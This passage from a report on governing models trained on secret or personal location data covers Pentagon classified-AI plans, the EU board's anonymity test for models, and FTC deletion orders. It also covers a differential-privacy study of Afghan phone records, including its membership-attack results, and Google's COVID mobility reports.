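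Raymond's company, Unstructured, prepares files for these systems, so he has a commercial interest in the comparison. His argument doesn't depend on his word, though, because an operator can test a library's access rules directly by logging in with limited access, requesting forbidden documents and seeing whether any come back. A model's weights have no such boundaries to inspect. Retrieval still fails if the access rules contain mistakes and, unlike training, it cannot teach an image classifier to recognise a new type of installation.

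### What has happened since March 2026

The public steps since then have concerned running models on classified systems. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements for such use, with seven companies according to the Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026). OpenAI describes its classified work in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, where it promises that engineers with security clearances will help the government and that cleared safety researchers will be involved.

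The infrastructure is moving more slowly. The cloud company CoreWeave plans to provide computing for classified work, but TNW (2026) reported at the end of July that the arrangement still depended on unsigned agreements. In August the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). This is evidence of a real check, but the approval was for unclassified work.

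As of early December 2026, no one had publicly confirmed that any company had trained a model on classified data under the March plan. If one does, outsiders may not learn of it. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of military AI contracts that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. Many are heavily redacted, so it is hard to tell what testing the Pentagon demands.

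Training a model on secrets also makes it harder to replace. The Pentagon began replacing Anthropic's models after a dispute over how the military could use them. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, according to an official, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by September. An agency that uses retrieval can connect its library to the new model, but one that trained secrets into the old model must train again and then guard or destroy every copy of the old weights.

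### When a model counts as anonymous in Europe

Regulators in the European Union have to judge separately whether each trained model is anonymous, because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does not apply to anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It declined to accept as a general rule the argument a developer might make that a model is only a list of numbers, over which the people in its training data have no rights.

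Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model itself is insignificant. The likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident, must also be insignificant. The regulator must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so the assessment covers attackers with white-box and black-box access.

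The Board expects regulators to look at how a developer chose and prepared the data, whether training included protections such as DP, and which attacks the developer tested. The tests it lists cover membership and attribute inference, exfiltration, regurgitation of training data, model inversion and reconstruction. It cautions that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. A model open to the public may need more demanding tests than one that only a company's employees can use.

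The opinion sets no number for "insignificant", whether a maximum true-positive rate, a minimum count of test records or a value of ε. A developer could therefore offer an attack's AUC of close to 0.5 as proof of anonymity, even if the attack identified a few people with near certainty. A regulator can use the opinion to ask for better evidence, but needs enough expertise to know what to ask for.

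Some location models would probably be ruled out as anonymous before anyone tested an attack on them. The Board does not regard a model as anonymous if its purpose is to provide information about the people whose data trained it. A place recommender that takes a user ID and returns that person's likely next stops seems to fit this description, although the opinion does not discuss recommenders. A traffic forecaster that predicts only total numbers of cars has a much stronger claim to anonymity, and attack tests would matter in assessing it.

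A model that is not anonymous is subject to the GDPR in its own right. Its owner needs a legal basis for keeping or selling the weights. If a thief copies them, the owner would normally have to notify the regulator within 72 hours, unless the theft is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A developer who claims that a model is anonymous has to keep documents that support the claim. Regulators can order the deletion of a model built from unlawfully processed data.

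Since the opinion, regulators have focused on making these tests practical. In 2025 the French regulator, CNIL, published advice on deciding whether a model falls under the GDPR. It also joined France's cybersecurity agency and other public bodies in a project called PANAME to build shared software for privacy tests on models. Under CNIL's advice, a system built around a non-anonymous model may fall outside the GDPR if its safeguards make extraction of personal data unlikely enough. That conclusion would be fragile for location models, because filters and query limits no longer protect the data once someone steals the weights.

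Regulators have mostly taken enforcement action on grounds other than model leakage. In December 2024 Italy's regulator announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, chiefly over its legal basis for training on personal data and what it had told people about that training. OpenAI challenged the fine in court. No European regulator appears to have published a decision based on attack tests of a location model, so nobody yet knows how much leakage a regulator would tolerate in such a model.

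### US orders against location brokers

The United States has no equivalent general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead uses its power over unfair and deceptive business practices. In January 2024 it announced its first order banning a company from selling sensitive location data, against the broker X-Mode Social and its successor, Outlogic. It announced further orders against InMarket the same month and against Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics in December 2024.

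Several of these orders apply to models as well as records. X-Mode and Gravy Analytics had to delete their historic location data and the products they had developed from it, a category that includes models and algorithms. The companies could keep data by getting consent from the people concerned or by removing what made it identifying or sensitive.

The FTC had already required companies in other fields to delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos as well as the models and algorithms it had developed with them.

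Deletion is the only one of these remedies that takes the model away from the company, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether the model leaks. It also discourages companies from using unlawfully obtained data first and deleting it later. But the main evidence of compliance is the company's own sworn statement. False statements carry legal penalties, yet an outsider cannot see whether a copy remains on a backup drive. Membership inference might show that a model still in use was trained on the banned records, but it cannot detect a copy that nobody can query.

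The exception for de-identified data is another weak point, because trajectories without names or device numbers are often still identifiable. The exception's value depends on how strictly the FTC checks it.

An order also cannot protect data that has already left the company. The FTC proposed an order against Gravy Analytics, but it was not yet final when the theft of the company's location data became public about a month later. If the company had already deleted its old records, there would have been less data to steal.

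### Noise on Afghan phone data

Data holders can check a defence before they release anything. The fullest example comes from humanitarian work, where governments and aid agencies use phone records to see where people are moving during an epidemic or after a disaster. In *Privacy Guarantees for Personal Mobility Data in Humanitarian Response*, Kohli, Aiken and Blumenstock (2023) measured how differential privacy affects decisions based on these records and how well an attack works on the protected data.

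Their largest dataset came from a phone operator in Afghanistan and covered about 7 million people over 305 days in 2020. It recorded a trip whenever someone made a call or sent a text in one region and then another in a different region. The method publishes a daily table of trips between every pair of regions, as follows:

1. Count the trips from each region to every other region.
2. Add random Laplace noise to every count, on a scale of 1/ε trips.
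3. Round each result to a whole number, and replace any result below 15 with zero.

Step 2 includes pairs of regions with no trips, so the method avoids the error that invalidated several published trajectory proofs. Step 3 is post-processing, so the guarantee still holds. This version protects one trip. To protect everything a person did in a day, the data holder caps each person's trips at T and multiplies the noise by T.

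At ε = 0.1, the noise changed the counts between provinces by a median of only six trips, or 2.54%. To see whether such errors matter, Kohli and colleagues simulated epidemics that spread with the recorded movements. In the simulations, a hypothetical official imposed restrictions wherever the estimated share of infected people reached 20%. The table shows how often decisions based on the protected counts matched those based on the raw counts. The ranges cover epidemics that began in Kabul, in Hirat or in a random region.

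| ε for each trip | Matching decisions, provinces | Matching decisions, districts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90–98% | 64–83% |
| 0.5 | 96–99% | 72–91% |
| 1.0 | 97–99% | 77–91% |

Province-level analysis therefore lost little at any of the three settings. At district level and ε = 0.1, up to 36% of decisions changed, which could mean closing the wrong markets or closing them too late. Trip counts between districts are smaller, so the same noise and the same threshold of 15 distort them more. Less populous regions were also affected more because their counts are smaller. An average of 18,602 trips a day left Kabul, compared with 3,733 from Hirat.

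These figures measure agreement with decisions made from raw phone data, and those decisions may be wrong. People without phones do not appear in the data, and the simulated official had information about infections only at the start.

The team also simulated sending aid after a battle in Kunduz in 2015 and an earthquake in Rwanda in 2008. At ε = 0.5, the protected data identified the three regions that received the most displaced people with 90–100% accuracy. Estimates of total trips out of the affected area were off by 2.5–8.3%. Much of that error came from deleting small counts, and stronger noise sometimes improved the estimate by lifting some of those counts above the deletion threshold. Data holders may therefore wrongly attribute such errors to DP.

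### What the attack on the Afghan data found

Kohli and colleagues then tried the membership attack that Pyrgelis and colleagues had designed for published counts. The attack reached an average AUC of 0.62–0.63 against the raw tables, and its AUC was between 0% and 3% lower against the protected tables.

The attack was fairly weak to begin with, and the defence barely weakened it further. The team argues that even a small improvement matters among 7 million people, and estimates that an attacker would identify roughly 100,000 fewer people as more likely than average to be in the data. That estimate is rough because an AUC does not translate directly into a number of people. It also doesn't show whether the noise helped the most exposed travellers, such as someone who regularly crosses between two remote districts.

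The small change is less surprising because the guarantee applies to each trip rather than to each person. Over the 305 days, the average person made 14 trips between provinces and 52 between districts. At ε = 0.5 per trip, that adds up to a personal ε of 7 for provinces and 26 for districts. Frequent travellers have far higher totals. Kohli and colleagues say that a total of 7 lets an attacker learn at most seven times more about someone than if their data had been left out. Under the definition of DP, however, including that person's data can change the probability of any output by a factor of up to e⁷, or about 1,100. A guarantee that loose does not rule out an attack much stronger than the one they ran.

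Short releases are much safer, so an aid agency can protect people better by publishing only on the days when it needs the data. In the week after the earthquake in Rwanda, the average person made 1.53 trips between provinces, which gives a total ε of 0.77.

Capping each person's trips gave stronger protection, but its effect on accuracy varied widely. For the Rwandan provinces, the error in the number of trips out of the area was about 5%, slightly lower than when protecting single trips. For Kunduz, capping raised the error from about 2% to 15–18%. The privacy loss still adds up over a long release. At a daily ε of 0.1, someone who travelled on all 305 days would reach a total ε of 30.5.

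The study also suggests how a data holder might choose ε. An official who can tolerate a typical error of 10 trips in each count needs an ε of at least √2/10, or about 0.14. The data holder can also try several values on past data and choose the smallest that keeps decisions accurate enough. The choice should be based on older records, because choosing ε by looking at the data for release can itself reveal something about them.

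### What Google documents about its mobility reports

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google published daily reports on how visits to shops, parks, workplaces and other places had changed in each area. According to its 2020 technical description, Google added differentially private noise to the counts and left out areas that were smaller than three square kilometres or where the noisy count of contributing users was below 100. Kohli and colleagues put the total privacy loss at 2.64 a day.

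An ε of 2.64 limits an attacker who sees one day's reports to identifying about 1.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The daily losses add up to 18.48 over a week and 805.2 over 305 days, and neither total gives a useful limit. Quoting only the 2.64 figure could therefore mislead readers, as happened with the separate set of trip counts that Google shared with researchers.

Google's documentation is more useful than a general promise that data are "anonymised", because outsiders can recalculate the guarantee, as Kohli and colleagues did, and see which period it covers. However, it explains a method and does not report an attack on the published figures or an outside inspection of the software that produced them.

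### Who checks what

| Regime | What it checks or requires | Who checks | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGA accreditation | Development methods, robustness and test procedures; no stated leakage test | NGA | General aims, but no leakage results |
| Pentagon training plan | Accredited data centres, security clearances and a performance trial on unclassified data | The Pentagon | Press reports of the plan |
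| European opinion on AI models | Whether personal data can be extracted from the weights or obtained by queries | Developers run the tests and national regulators review them | The criteria and some enforcement decisions, but seldom the test results |
| FTC orders | Limits on selling location data, and deletion of data and models | The company makes sworn reports, which the FTC can investigate | The orders, but little proof of deletion |
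| Humanitarian study of phone data | A DP proof, a membership attack and errors in decisions | Kohli and colleagues, who designed the method | Method and results |
| Google's mobility reports | DP noise and removal of small areas | Google | Method and settings, but no attack results |
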